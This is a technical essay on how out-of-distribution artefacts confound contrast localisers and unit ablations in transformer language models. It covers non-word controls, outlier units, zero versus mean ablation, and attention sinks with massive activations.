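# Out-of-distribution artefacts when degraded stimuli are fed to trained networks

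## Degraded control stimuli and what makes a response an artefact

A neural network is a mathematical function with many weights, numbers that training adjusts using a large set of examples. Training doesn't show which part of the network is responsible for which ability. To find out, researchers often compare the network's responses to an intact input, such as a sentence or a photograph, and a degraded stimulus, an input from which they have deliberately removed some level of structure, such as word order, meaning or image layout. If part of the network responds differently to the two, they conclude that it is involved with the level of structure they removed.

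Scrambled sentences and photographs are also rare in training data. A difference in response is a functional contrast if it comes from the presence or absence of the level under study, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) artefact if it comes from the input's distance from the training data. Both can produce the same numbers, and a researcher who mistakes an artefact for a functional contrast will credit some component with a function it does not have.

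### The logic of subtraction

The comparison comes from a nineteenth-century method. Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*, credit Franciscus Donders (1818–1889) with the first use of subtraction to study cognition. Donders subtracted people's simple reaction times from their reaction times when they had to choose between responses, and he took the difference as the time that choosing requires. Brain imaging later applied the same subtraction to brain activity. Researchers record activity in a condition of interest and in a control condition with similar sensory input and button presses, subtract the control activity, and attribute the remainder to whatever process only the condition of interest requires. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on one optical imaging method, recommends several different control conditions,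 because a single one gives less confidence that the activity is specific to that process.

Subtraction works only if the extra process can be added without altering the others, an assumption known as pure insertion. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) rejects this assumption for the brain and gives a counterexample. Part of the lower temporal lobe responds when people recognise objects. Retrieving an object's name does not activate this region by itself, but it greatly changes the region's response during recognition. The paper proposes a factorial design instead, in which researchers vary two factors independently to estimate the effect of each and their interaction.

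That objection concerns the processes a researcher means to study. Degraded controls raise another, because removing a level from a stimulus also makes the stimulus strange.

### The degradation ladder

The best-known set of degraded texts comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygenation. In *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010) wanted a language localiser, a procedure that selects brain regions separately in each person by how differently they respond to target and control stimuli. Their main contrast compared sentences with lists of pronounceable non-words. They preferred this to the older comparison of language with a blank screen or a fixation cross, which plausibly picks up plenty of non-linguistic processing too. The design also included two intermediate conditions.

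| Rung | Example | Word meaning | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | THE DOG CHASED THE CAT ALL DAY LONG | yes | yes |
| Unconnected words | BECKY STOP HE THE LEAVES BED LIVE MAXIME'S | yes | no |
| Jabberwocky sentences | THE GOU TWUPED THE VAG ALL LUS RALL | no | yes |
| Unconnected non-words | BOKER DESH HE THE DRILES LER CICE FRISTY'S | no | no |

A graded series of this kind, which removes more and more structure, is a degradation ladder. The term doesn't quite fit the two middle conditions, since neither is more degraded than the other. Fedorenko et al. (2016) describe the same four conditions as varying word meaning and sentence structure independently, which makes the series a two-by-two factorial design.

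The 2010 team made the word lists by scrambling words across many sentences. For the Jabberwocky condition, they kept the function words and grammatical endings, broke the content words into syllables and recombined the syllables into non-words of matching length. In the first set of materials, words and non-words did not differ significantly in number of letters (P = 0.11) or in the frequency of their letter pairs (P = 0.29), though a non-significant test is weak evidence that two sets are equal. As the team acknowledged, the word lists and Jabberwocky don't fully remove what they are meant to remove. A word list may contain fragments such as "the leaves", and a reader of Jabberwocky can work out that "florped" describes an action.

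In most of the 13 brain regions identified with the localiser, responses to the two middle conditions fell between those to sentences and those to non-words, and no region showed a significant interaction between meaning and structure. Mollica and colleagues (2020) describe the general pattern as a response that appears to scale with how language-like the input is. A region that processes both words and structure would show this pattern, but so would a region whose response simply falls as the input gets stranger.

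Images can be degraded in similar steps. Patch shuffling cuts a picture into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random, which preserves texture and colour within each square but destroys the overall layout. Phase scrambling uses the Fourier transform, which expresses the picture as a sum of wave patterns, each with an amplitude (the strength of the wave) and a phase (where its crests fall). The researcher keeps the amplitudes and randomises the phases. The result has the original's balance of coarse and fine variation but no recognisable objects, and looks rather like cloud. Noise is the most severe method, in which the researcher replaces the pixels with random values or adds such values in increasing amounts. Each method also introduces features of its own. Shuffling creates sharp seams where squares from different places meet, and independent pixel noise has far more fine-grained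 variation than any ordinary photograph.

### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models and many image models are transformers, which first split their input into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and usually a small square patch in an image. Common words tend to be single tokens, while an invented word such as TWUPED usually splits into several, so two strings with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens.

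The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At every token position, layer *l* computes an update *u* and adds it to the vector already there:

x(l+1) = x(l) + u(l)

The residual stream is the running vector that the layers read from and add to. A unit is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) extended the language localiser to language models. They count 131,072 units in Llama-3-8B, with 4,096 in each of its 32 layers.

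The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates:

‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

Because the norm squares each coordinate, a single extreme value can dominate it. If 4,095 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 1,000, the norm is about 1,002. Without the large coordinate, it would be about 64.

Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. For each position the network computes a score *s* for every token it can draw on, converts the scores into weights, and takes a weighted sum of information from those tokens. The conversion uses the softmax function:

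wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Softmax attention weights are always positive and add up to one, so the network must attend to something even when no token is relevant. Language models and standard image classifiers also use a softmax at the output, where it converts scores for the possible next tokens or object classes into probabilities. These probabilities add up to one for any input, so the network cannot reject an input as a whole unless its designers have added a "none of these" option.

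The training distribution is the population of inputs from which the training examples come, including how common each kind of input is. An input is out of distribution when it would be a very improbable draw from that population. Researchers have no single agreed measure of how far out of distribution an input is. For text, one candidate is surprisal, the negative log probability that a language model assigns to a token. But when a document repeats one word a hundred times, the word soon has low surprisal, even though few documents look like that. Other measures compare an input's activation vectors with those that ordinary inputs produce, and they may rank the same inputs differently.

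### Three terms in one difference

Let R be any response a researcher can record: the activation of a unit, a norm, a probability at the output. The difference between an intact and a degraded input then has three parts:

R(intact) − R(degraded) = F + O + I

F is the effect of the missing level, and a functional contrast consists only of F. O is the OOD artefact, the effect of distance from the training data. The term I is the combined effect of incidental differences, such as a different number of tokens or the seams in a shuffled image.

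Suppose a unit's average response is 5 to sentences and 2 to non-words. The difference of 3 could be all F. It could equally be all O, if the unit is insensitive to language and just less active on unfamiliar input. Or F could be 5 and O −2, in which case the artefact hides part of a real effect. One equation cannot determine three unknowns, and a larger sample does not help because it only makes the estimate of the sum more precise.

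Matching the stimuli shrinks I but leaves O unchanged. Systematic reviewers of imaging work already look for such matching. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, for instance, checks whether language and control conditions are similar in visual, auditory, motor and cognitive demands, and in accuracy and reaction time. *An information theory account of cognitive control* raises a closely related complaint about brain imaging, that a difference between conditions may reflect how much information they carry or how probable their events are, which researchers almost never measure.

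It might seem that the two-by-two design solves the problem, since it yields several contrasts at once. It does not. Write S, W, J and N for the mean responses to the four rungs, in the order of the table, and o with the corresponding subscript for the part of each response that is due to distance. Leaving incidental differences aside, the usual estimate of the effect of sentence structure is

½[(S − W) + (J − N)] = F(structure) + ½[(o_S − o_W) + (o_J − o_N)]

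The second part is zero if scrambling the words leaves the distance effect unchanged, or if the two differences cancel. We can't safely assume either, because scrambled text is less like ordinary text than the original. The design therefore separates word meaning from sentence structure, but it doesn't separate either from how unusual the text is. Testing for an interaction won't reveal the artefact either, because if each manipulation adds a fixed amount to the distance effect, the interaction is zero, as it would be for two independent functional effects.

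The equation simply adds its terms, as does the general linear model, which Friston, in *Imaging neuroscience*, calls the most prevalent model in the field. But networks contain many non-linear operations, so the loss of word order may well have a different effect among non-words than in familiar surroundings. The loss of word order is also what makes the scrambled sentence strange, so F and O may not be separate causes at all. They can still be distinguished if each is defined by what would happen with other inputs. F is the change that would follow if the level disappeared while distance stayed fixed, and O is the change that would follow if the input moved equally far away with the level intact. To estimate either, a researcher needs inputs that change only one of the two factors, either odd inputs that keep the level or ordinary ones that lack it.

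### Why the problem is sharper in networks

Human readers also find non-words strange. Fedorenko and colleagues, who invented the localiser, worried that sentences might produce a stronger response simply because they are more engaging. In their second experiment, they therefore showed participants each string and then asked whether a probe word had appeared in it. Meaningless strings are harder to remember, so this task should draw more attention to the non-words and reverse the confound. Accuracy fell from 98.4% for sentences to 91.8% and 88.0% for the intermediate conditions and 85.5% for non-words, and the response to sentences was still stronger.

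Later work locates much of the brain's reaction to difficult material outside the language regions. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, tested 52 people on six versions of the localiser, with each person completing several. The language network responded more to sentences in all six. The multiple-demand network, a separate set of regions that responds to many kinds of mental effort, responded more to non-words in four. One of those four required only a button press after each string, so task difficulty cannot fully explain the preference for non-words. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* reports that this preference disappeared when 24 participants read at high speed, because the multiple-demand network's response to sentences rose while its response to non-words barely changed. The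 strangeness of non-words therefore cannot fully explain the preference either.

As further support for the brain localiser, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) point out in *The language network as a natural kind* that the same regions emerge when the control is backwards or muffled speech. All of these controls are strange to the listener, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the result isn't due to incidental differences between stimuli than that it isn't due to strangeness. Recordings made without any task are better evidence against strangeness, because they involve no degraded stimulus and correlated activity alone picks out much the same network.

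These safeguards do not carry over when a researcher applies the contrast to a transformer. Nobody has a validated multiple-demand network to exclude in advance, and all layers write to a shared residual stream, so a response to unusual input can appear in the same units that process language. A unit's activation also has no ceiling comparable to the physiological limit on how strongly a neuron can fire. Training adjusts the weights only to do well on the training examples, so whatever the network computes far from those examples is a by-product.

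The contrast with people should not be overstated, because training text from the web includes many garbled strings, word lists and misspellings, and a model may have been trained on more of these than any person has read. Researchers need to test, for each model, whether a given list of non-words is far from the training data.

### Signatures of an artefact

If distance from the training data drives a response, there may be signs of this that do not depend on which level of structure is missing. One is an unusually large activation norm at some token positions, often because a few units take extreme values. Those few values can make an average over units or positions differ between conditions even if the rest of the network is unchanged.

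A shift in attention sinks can also cause an artefact. An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention whatever its meaning, often the first token in the text. If a degraded input weakens or moves the sink, the weights on all other tokens change too, because the weights must add up to one. Units in later layers may respond differently for that reason alone.

A network makes a confident error when its output assigns high probability to one answer for an input that has no right answer, such as an image of pure noise. This can happen because softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, and an input far from the training data can produce a wide gap by accident. High confidence on both a photograph and its scrambled version therefore does not show that the scrambled version still contains the object.

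## Sentences against non-words in language models

Of the degraded stimuli, lists of non-words have lost the most structure and are also furthest from ordinary text. A functional effect is therefore hardest to tell apart from an OOD artefact when non-words are compared with intact sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues used this comparison to look for a language network inside language models.

### Selecting the units

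They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, materials that neuroscientists already use with people. One of the sentences is "to the directors the problem appeared a matter of intrigue or diplomacy", and one of the strings begins "ot momp vo detlerence frot mogs". After every layer, they recorded each unit's activation at the final token. They then compared the magnitudes of these activations (their size regardless of sign) between the two conditions with Welch's t-test:

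t = (m_S − m_N) / √(s_S²/n_S + s_N²/n_N)

Here m is a unit's mean magnitude in a condition, s is the standard deviation of that magnitude across stimuli, and n is the number of stimuli. A high t means that the difference between the means is large compared with the uncertainty about them. The units with the highest positive t values make up the model's language network. At a threshold of 1%, this network contains 1,310 units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

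The procedure keeps only positive values, so it excludes units that respond more strongly to non-words. This removes artefacts from units that become more active whenever the input is strange, but not from units that become less active. Because the procedure selects a fixed percentage of units, it also finds a language network of the same relative size in every model, even one in which no unit has anything to do with language. Evidence that the selected units process language therefore has to come from how they behave in later tests, not from the selection itself.

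The original sentences and non-word strings have the same number of words but different numbers of tokens, because invented words split into more tokens than common ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore cut every input to at most twelve tokens. Since twelve words have at least twelve tokens, all the inputs should be equally long after the cut, but they no longer contain the same number of words. If each non-word splits into two or three tokens, the model receives only the first four to six non-words, and the final token will often be a fragment from the middle of one. A sentence made of common words loses little or nothing, and its final token is usually a whole word. A unit that distinguishes whole words from fragments could thus be mistaken for a language unit.

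### What happens when the units are removed

To test whether the selected units matter, the team removed them from ten models and measured how much performance fell. They used three benchmarks: SyntaxGym, which tests syntactic knowledge; BLiMP, which contains pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar or word use; and GLUE, a set of broader comprehension tasks. The model's answer is the candidate with the lower surprisal. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen units from the rest of the model, and repeated this with three random draws.

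Removing only 0.125% of the units caused a clear drop of 0.8 standard deviations (Cohen's d), compared with 0.1 for random units. The table gives the average score over the three benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | Units in 0.125% | Intact | Selected 0.125% removed | Random 0.125% removed | Selected 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 57 | 69.2 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 49.0 | 67.9 |
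| GPT2-XL | 96 | 71.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 46 | 69.7 | 45.4 | 69.5 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 107 | 74.8 | 54.2 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 72.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 122 | 77.7 | 54.9 | 77.3 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 163 | 72.4 | 51.6 | 72.5 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 256 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 75.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 163 | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
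| Mistral-7B | 163 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.7 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 181 | 69.6 | 65.0 | 69.4 | 42.1 | 69.1 |

Removing the selected 0.125% of units lowered scores by an average of 12.3 points, compared with 0.3 for random units, but the effect varied widely between models. Gemma-2B lost 24 points after the removal of only 46 units, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost less than two after the removal of 163. These counts may overstate how many distinct coordinates were removed. All layers add to the same residual stream, so a coordinate that separates the conditions at one layer will often do so at the next, where it counts as another unit. Gemma-2B has 18 layers, so its 46 units could in principle be as few as three coordinates.

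With 1% of the units removed, four of the ten models scored within four points of chance (50%) on BLiMP. Their generated text also broke down. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B mostly repeated the word "fool", but it still completed the familiar sentence when random units were removed instead.

Damage on this scale shows that the units are necessary for something, but not that they are specific to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that a model without them can't do any task posed in words, which for these models means every task. People with damage to the brain's language regions can often still do arithmetic or reason about other people's beliefs. The closest thing to a dissociation in the models is that scores on two GLUE tasks, judging whether a sentence is acceptable and classifying its sentiment, fell much more than scores on two inference tasks. The team suggests that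 the inference tasks may rely on other units. Scores on those tasks may also have started low, with less room to fall.

### The response profile

The team also measured the selected units' responses to all four conditions, using sentences and non-words held out from selection. The response profile resembled the brain's, with responses to the two middle conditions falling between those to sentences and non-words. Random units had a different profile.

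The two ends of this profile add little new information. The team chose the units because they responded more to sentences than to non-words, so finding the same order with fresh stimuli shows only that the selection was reliable. The conditions in between are more interesting, but their results are as ambiguous as they are in the brain, since the increasing strangeness of the stimuli could produce the same order on its own.

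Three further conditions used arithmetic equations, C++ code and random characters, with the same number of tokens as the other conditions. The selected units responded less to all three than to natural language. Random characters have the same problem as the non-words, but code does not, because most of the ten models saw a good deal of it in training. A weak response to code therefore can't easily be put down to unfamiliarity. This is the study's most direct evidence against a pure OOD reading. However, the result is an average over many units, and code also differs from sentences in simpler ways, such as how often the last token is a bracket or a semicolon.

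A comparison with brain data avoids degraded text. The team trained a regression to predict people's fMRI responses to sentences from a model's activations for the same sentences, then tested it on responses not used to fit it. When they used few units, the selected ones gave better predictions than random ones, but this advantage did not last as the sets grew. In data from 15 people who read short passages, it was statistically significant at 0.0625% of the units but not at 0.125%. In data from five people who read 1,000 separate sentences, it remained significant up to 0.25%. Some of the top-ranked units therefore evidently carry information relevant to language in the brain. For the full 1%, the set whose removal severely impairs the models, a permutation test, which compares the result with what random relabelling produces, showed no significant difference in either dataset (P = 0.084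 and 0.458).

### The outlier objection

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer a different explanation for the ablation results. Earlier studies had found outlier units, whose magnitudes are up to 20 times those of others in the same layer. They argue that a method that looks for differences in activation is prone to pick out these units because all their values are large. Removing them harms the model whatever their function. They cite other work which found that performance collapses even if these units' values are only stored with low precision. On this account, AlKhamissi and colleagues may have found and removed outlier units rather than a language network.

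This objection is separate from the OOD artefact, because if size alone were enough for selection, the localiser would select the same outlier units with any control condition, even an ordinary one. The objection combines a claim about selection with a claim about ablation, and one holds up better than the other.

The claim about selection is wrong as it stands, because the localiser ranks units by t and not by the raw difference. Multiply all of a unit's activations by 20. The difference between the means becomes 20 times larger, but so do both standard deviations, and the factor cancels. When the two conditions have the same number of stimuli n and the same spread, the formula reduces to

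t = (δ / v) × √(n/2)

where δ is the difference between the means as a fraction of the sentence mean, and v is the standard deviation as a fraction of that mean. The unit's size no longer appears. With n = 240, the square root is about 10.95. Three invented units show what follows.

| Unit | Mean, sentences | Mean, non-words | Standard deviation | Drop for non-words | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
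| Ordinary | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20% | 4.4 |
| The same, times 20 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 20% | 4.4 |
| Large and nearly constant | 20.0 | 19.5 | 1.0 | 2.5% | 5.5 |

The third unit ranks above the others, even though its value shifts by only 2.5% between conditions, because that value varies so little from one input to the next. Most units vary much more. If a unit's activations follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the standard deviation of its magnitude is about three quarters of the mean magnitude. To reach a t of 5.5, such a unit's typical magnitude would have to be about a third lower for non-words.

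The objection therefore still holds in a modified form. An outlier unit is at risk of selection if it is nearly constant, because even a small response to OOD input can then give it a large t. Suppose that non-words reduce the magnitude of every unit in a layer by 2.5%, for some reason unrelated to language. The third unit in the table would still have a t of 5.5, but the first would have a t of only about 0.55. The localiser would then select the steadiest units in the layer, whatever they do. Checking whether this happened would require the mean and spread of each selected unit in both conditions, which the published t-based ranking doesn't provide.

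### What setting a unit to zero does

The claim about ablation holds up better. Hanna and colleagues criticise ablations that set a removed unit's value to zero, because units are seldom exactly zero in normal operation. Zeroing them can therefore give the later layers an activation vector unlike any they received in training, so the ablation itself is out of distribution even if the text is a normal sentence. If performance drops, the cause may be the loss of what the unit contributed or the later layers' response to an abnormal vector, and we can't tell which from the drop alone.

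How abnormal the vector becomes depends on the unit. Zero is two standard deviations from the usual value for the ordinary unit in the table, which has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but twenty for the large, steady unit. Most transformers also rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer, so removing a large value indirectly changes all the others. In a layer with 4,096 units, ten of size 20 and the rest of size 1, the norm of the vector is about 90. Without the ten large units it is about 64, so after rescaling, every remaining unit is about 40% larger than it should be. Removing ten ordinary units instead would change the rest by less than 0.1%.

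AlKhamissi and colleagues chose their control units at random, without matching them for magnitude. If outlier units are few, a random set will usually contain none. If a model had three in each of 18 layers, or 54 in total, a random 0.125% of its units would include at least one outlier in about 6% of draws, and a random 1% would in about 42%. So the nearly harmless random ablations in the table don't show that ablating equally large units with no role in language would be harmless. Ablating control units with the same magnitudes would test this directly.

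The published scores weakly suggest that some random draws did hit such units. In Gemma-2B, removing a random 0.5% of units lowered scores by less than one point on average, but removing a random 1% lowered them by more than nine, and most of that loss was on SyntaxGym, where the score fell from 80 to 66. If the damage depended only on the number of units removed, it would probably rise more smoothly. One unlucky draw among the three could produce such a jump, though the averages can't confirm it.

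Steering research has run into a similar problem with unequal interventions. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to push a model towards a concept. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared Qwen3 models of different sizes and found that the same nominal strength displaced the residual stream by 12% to 27% of its norm, with no regular relation to model size. Larger models had seemed easier to steer, but the trend disappeared when the paper expressed strength as a fraction of the norm. Zeroing equal numbers of units likewise does not make interventions equally strong.

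Mean ablation removes a unit by replacing its activation with the average over a dataset. Hanna and colleagues consider this less harmful than zeroing but note that the result can still be out of distribution, because a combination of averages may not resemble the vector for any actual input. Activation patching avoids this problem by inserting the value the unit had on another real input.

They use patching in their own search for a language network. They tested five models on five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones, such as recalling a country's capital. For each task, they looked for the circuit, the smallest set of connections between the model's components that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on the task. They replaced activations outside the circuit with those from a related input, such as "The key on the cabinet" for "The keys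 on the cabinet", rather than with zeros. If one network served all formal language tasks, their circuits should overlap heavily, but a typical pair of formal tasks shared only 15% of the connections in either circuit, compared with 11% for a formal and a functional task. A formal circuit did perform other formal tasks better than functional ones, so the formal tasks may still have some mechanisms in common. Because these circuits consist of connections rather than residual-stream units, their low overlap doesn't show that the units found by the localiser are spurious.

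### Replication with grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a reply. The team includes Greta Tuckute, who worked on the original language-model study, and Evelina Fedorenko, who developed the brain localiser. They kept the selection procedure (final-token activations, absolute values, Welch's t-test and the top 1% of units) but replaced the non-words with ungrammatical sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. An ungrammatical sentence is still less likely to occur in training text than its grammatical partner, so some distance remains between the conditions. But the two sentences share nearly all their words and most of their structure, so the distance must be far smaller than for a string of non-words.

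In seven models, the researchers ran the localiser separately on two halves of the pairs for a phenomenon, and the two sets of units overlapped by 63% to 95%. Zeroing the units reduced accuracy on held-out pairs by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. A contrast can therefore identify units whose removal does more harm than removing random units, even without a severely degraded control.

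The team also tested the outlier explanation. They took only the grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and ran the localiser on two halves of this sham dataset. They reasoned that if the localiser simply favoured units with unusual magnitude or variance, the two halves should again produce the same units. The overlap was 1.03%, close to the 1% expected by chance. This agrees with the algebra above, since size alone doesn't affect t. But for the same reason, the control was almost certain to come out near chance. A nearly constant unit gets a high t only if the conditions really differ, however slightly, and random labels remove all real differences. The test therefore leaves open whether the localiser selects nearly constant outlier units that shift a little whenever a sentence is odd.

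Other results from the study bear on that possibility more directly. If a fixed group of steady units reacted to every kind of oddity, the same units should appear for all 67 phenomena. No unit in any model did, and some pairs of phenomena had almost no selected units in common. The extra damage also persisted when the researchers set the units to their means, which hardly changes a nearly constant unit. The large, steady unit in the table moves by 20 when set to zero but typically by only about 1 when set to its mean. If the extra damage came only from losing large constant values, mean ablation should have removed most of it.

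Gemma-3-4B fits the outlier account better than the other models do. It had the largest average loss from ablation, 20.9 points, and contains the most widely shared unit, which was among the top 1% for 52 of the 67 phenomena. That unit may do something that many grammatical rules require, or it may respond steadily to anything unusual. In DeepSeek-LLM-7B, the average loss was only 0.8 points, less than the loss from ablating random units across all models. The difference between selected and random units is also much less clear with larger sets. When 5% of units were ablated, the loss was 15.2 points for selected units and 12.7 for random ones.

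This evidence is encouraging but indirect for the sentence and non-word localiser. The new study tests different units, mostly in different models, and its contrast isolates particular points of grammar. It makes an explanation based entirely on outliers less plausible, but it does not examine the specific units that AlKhamissi and colleagues removed.

### Localisers that fail on well-formed text

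AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two localisers in which both conditions are ordinary text. One looks for a counterpart to the brain's multiple-demand network by comparing hard arithmetic, such as 151 + 192, with easy arithmetic, such as 7 + 15. The other looks for a counterpart to the network for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, by comparing stories about a person with a false belief to stories about an outdated photograph, map or record. If either localiser fails, degraded input can't be the cause.

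The results varied between models, and removing random units sometimes reduced accuracy at least as much as removing the selected ones. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy on false-belief questions fell from 82% to 77% without the theory-of-mind units, but to 47% without random units. In Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, it fell from 51% to 18% in both cases, while accuracy on true-belief questions rose from 86% to 98% and 97%, respectively. Phi-3.5 seems to have started giving one kind of answer regardless of the story, which looks more like a new response bias than the loss of a particular ability.

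Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated these tests on a larger scale, with 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, from 3 to 90 billion parameters. They zeroed the 1% of units with the highest t-values, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1% (15 random sets per model), then tested the models on three benchmarks of false-belief questions and three of mathematical or visual reasoning. Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any of the six. On MATH, a set of 4,914 mathematics questions, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing the top units or random ones. The localisers also failed to separate the two abilities. On all three false-belief benchmarks, removing the units selected with arithmetic caused a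 larger drop than removing those selected with false-belief stories.

Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least active and find it surprising that they matter, but their ranking suggests a less surprising reading. The lowest t-values are the most negative, and a unit with a strongly negative t responds more to the control condition rather than being inactive. For the arithmetic localiser, such a unit is more active for easy sums than for hard ones, and there is no reason it shouldn't be useful in mathematics. The altered outlier objection also predicts damage from the bottom units. A large, nearly constant unit that shifts slightly will have an extreme t in the direction of the shift, so it can rank at the top or the bottom.

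The theory-of-mind localiser also has a simpler weakness, which is that it uses only ten stories per condition. With so few, roughly one unit in a hundred would have a t above 2.5 even if the type of story made no difference to any unit. The top 1% can then consist largely of units selected by chance, and removing them should do about as much damage as removing random units. The arithmetic localiser uses 100 problems per condition, so chance affects its selection less. However, its contrast is narrow, and a unit that only distinguishes three-digit from one-digit numbers would score highly on it.

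Wu and colleagues' audit also looked for units specific to English or Chinese, using the same well-formed text in two analyses. One ranked units by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much each unit's activity affects the model's prediction error. The other ranked them by the difference in activation magnitude between the languages, which is closer to the localiser's method. Removing the units found for either language affected that language but also harmed the other. This cross-language harm was greater in one direction under the first ranking and in the opposite direction under the second. When a localiser's result changes or fails without any degraded input, the cause is how researchers rank and remove units, so replacing a degraded control with a well-formed one will not fix it.

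## Attention sinks and large norms under repeated and random tokens

Strangeness alone can produce a difference between sentences and degraded text only if some part of the network reacts to strange text regardless of which level of structure is missing. Massive activations and attention sinks are natural candidates. A massive activation is an extremely large value in a few fixed units at a few token positions, usually at the same token as the attention sink. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers* and report sinks in many kinds of transformer, consistently at tokens that carry little information, such as the first token in a language model.

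Massive activations affect only a few tokens, whereas the outlier units in the dispute over ablation are large at nearly every position. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites work that found the two to be distinct.

### How the first token becomes a sink

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The attention block usually contains many heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel. In most language models attention is causal, which means that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, and softmax gives it a weight of one. As a result, the attention block applies the same linear transformation to the first token in every text.

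Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced what happens next in Llama and Qwen models. The fixed transformation turns the first token's vector towards a particular direction, r, and an early feed-forward block amplifies whatever lies along that direction. For a few units, the block's output is approximately

output ≈ λ (r · h)²

where h is the normalised vector that enters the block and λ is a constant that is exceptionally large for those units. Because of the square, a vector with ten times the component along r produces an output a hundred times as large. The affected units share nearly the same r, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. In Llama 2 7B this happens in the second of 32 layers.

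Almost any token can produce massive activations when it comes first in a text. When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary token in first position, 31,887 of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 tokens did so, and the share was above 98% in all seven models. The same tokens rarely produced massive activations later in a text. Full stops and line breaks are the main exceptions, because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves, much as a first token does.

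The large values stay in the residual stream until one or a few blocks near the end cancel them by adding large values of the opposite sign. The blocks in between add values that are two to three orders of magnitude smaller. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured the norm of the first token's vector in Llama-3.2-3B. It starts at 1.1, reaches 20 after the first layer, stays near 593 through the middle of the network, and falls to 248 at the last layer. In the middle layers, the norm at other positions is typically about 14 times smaller, or roughly 42.

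A large norm does not attract attention directly, because the network normalises each vector before the attention block. The usual method, RMSNorm, rescales a vector h with d coordinates to a length of √d:

h̃ = √d · h / ‖h‖

If a vector has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1, normalisation reduces the large coordinate to about 64 and each of the others to about 0.06. The differences between words are mostly in the small coordinates, so they almost vanish. Tokens with massive activations therefore enter the attention block as nearly the same vector, whichever words they are.

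Attention compares a query vector q from the token that is looking with a key vector k from each token it can draw on. Leaving aside a constant and the treatment of position, the score is

q · k = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is shorter than other tokens' keys, so its high scores come from the angle. A nearly constant input gives a nearly constant key, and training can align the queries of many heads with it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, observed the same order of events in Qwen3-4B, where massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and sinks in the next.

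### What the sink does

Softmax forces a head to distribute all of its attention weight, even when no earlier token is useful to it. The sink lets the head put that weight where it has little effect. A head takes a third vector, the value, from each token, and the first token's value is unusually short. If a head puts 95% of its weight on a token whose value is close to zero, only 5% is left for other tokens, so the head adds very little to the residual stream.

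Experiments by two groups support this account. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, which doesn't require the weights to add up to one, and no sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters. Sun and colleagues kept softmax but gave each head an explicit gate, a multiplier computed from the current vector that can reduce the head's output. The share of sink heads fell from 46.0% to 6.4%, and the models predicted text just as well. They also found far fewer sinks when they trained models only on predictions that had at least 1,024 tokens of context. They conclude that sinks help heads ignore distant text when only nearby words matter.

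The sink seems to carry almost no content. Ruscio and colleagues tried to read the topic of a text from the vectors at the positions with the most attention, and did no better than chance. This result was almost inevitable for models such as Llama, which automatically place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of every text. The BOS token can't attend to anything after it, so its vector is the same for every text.

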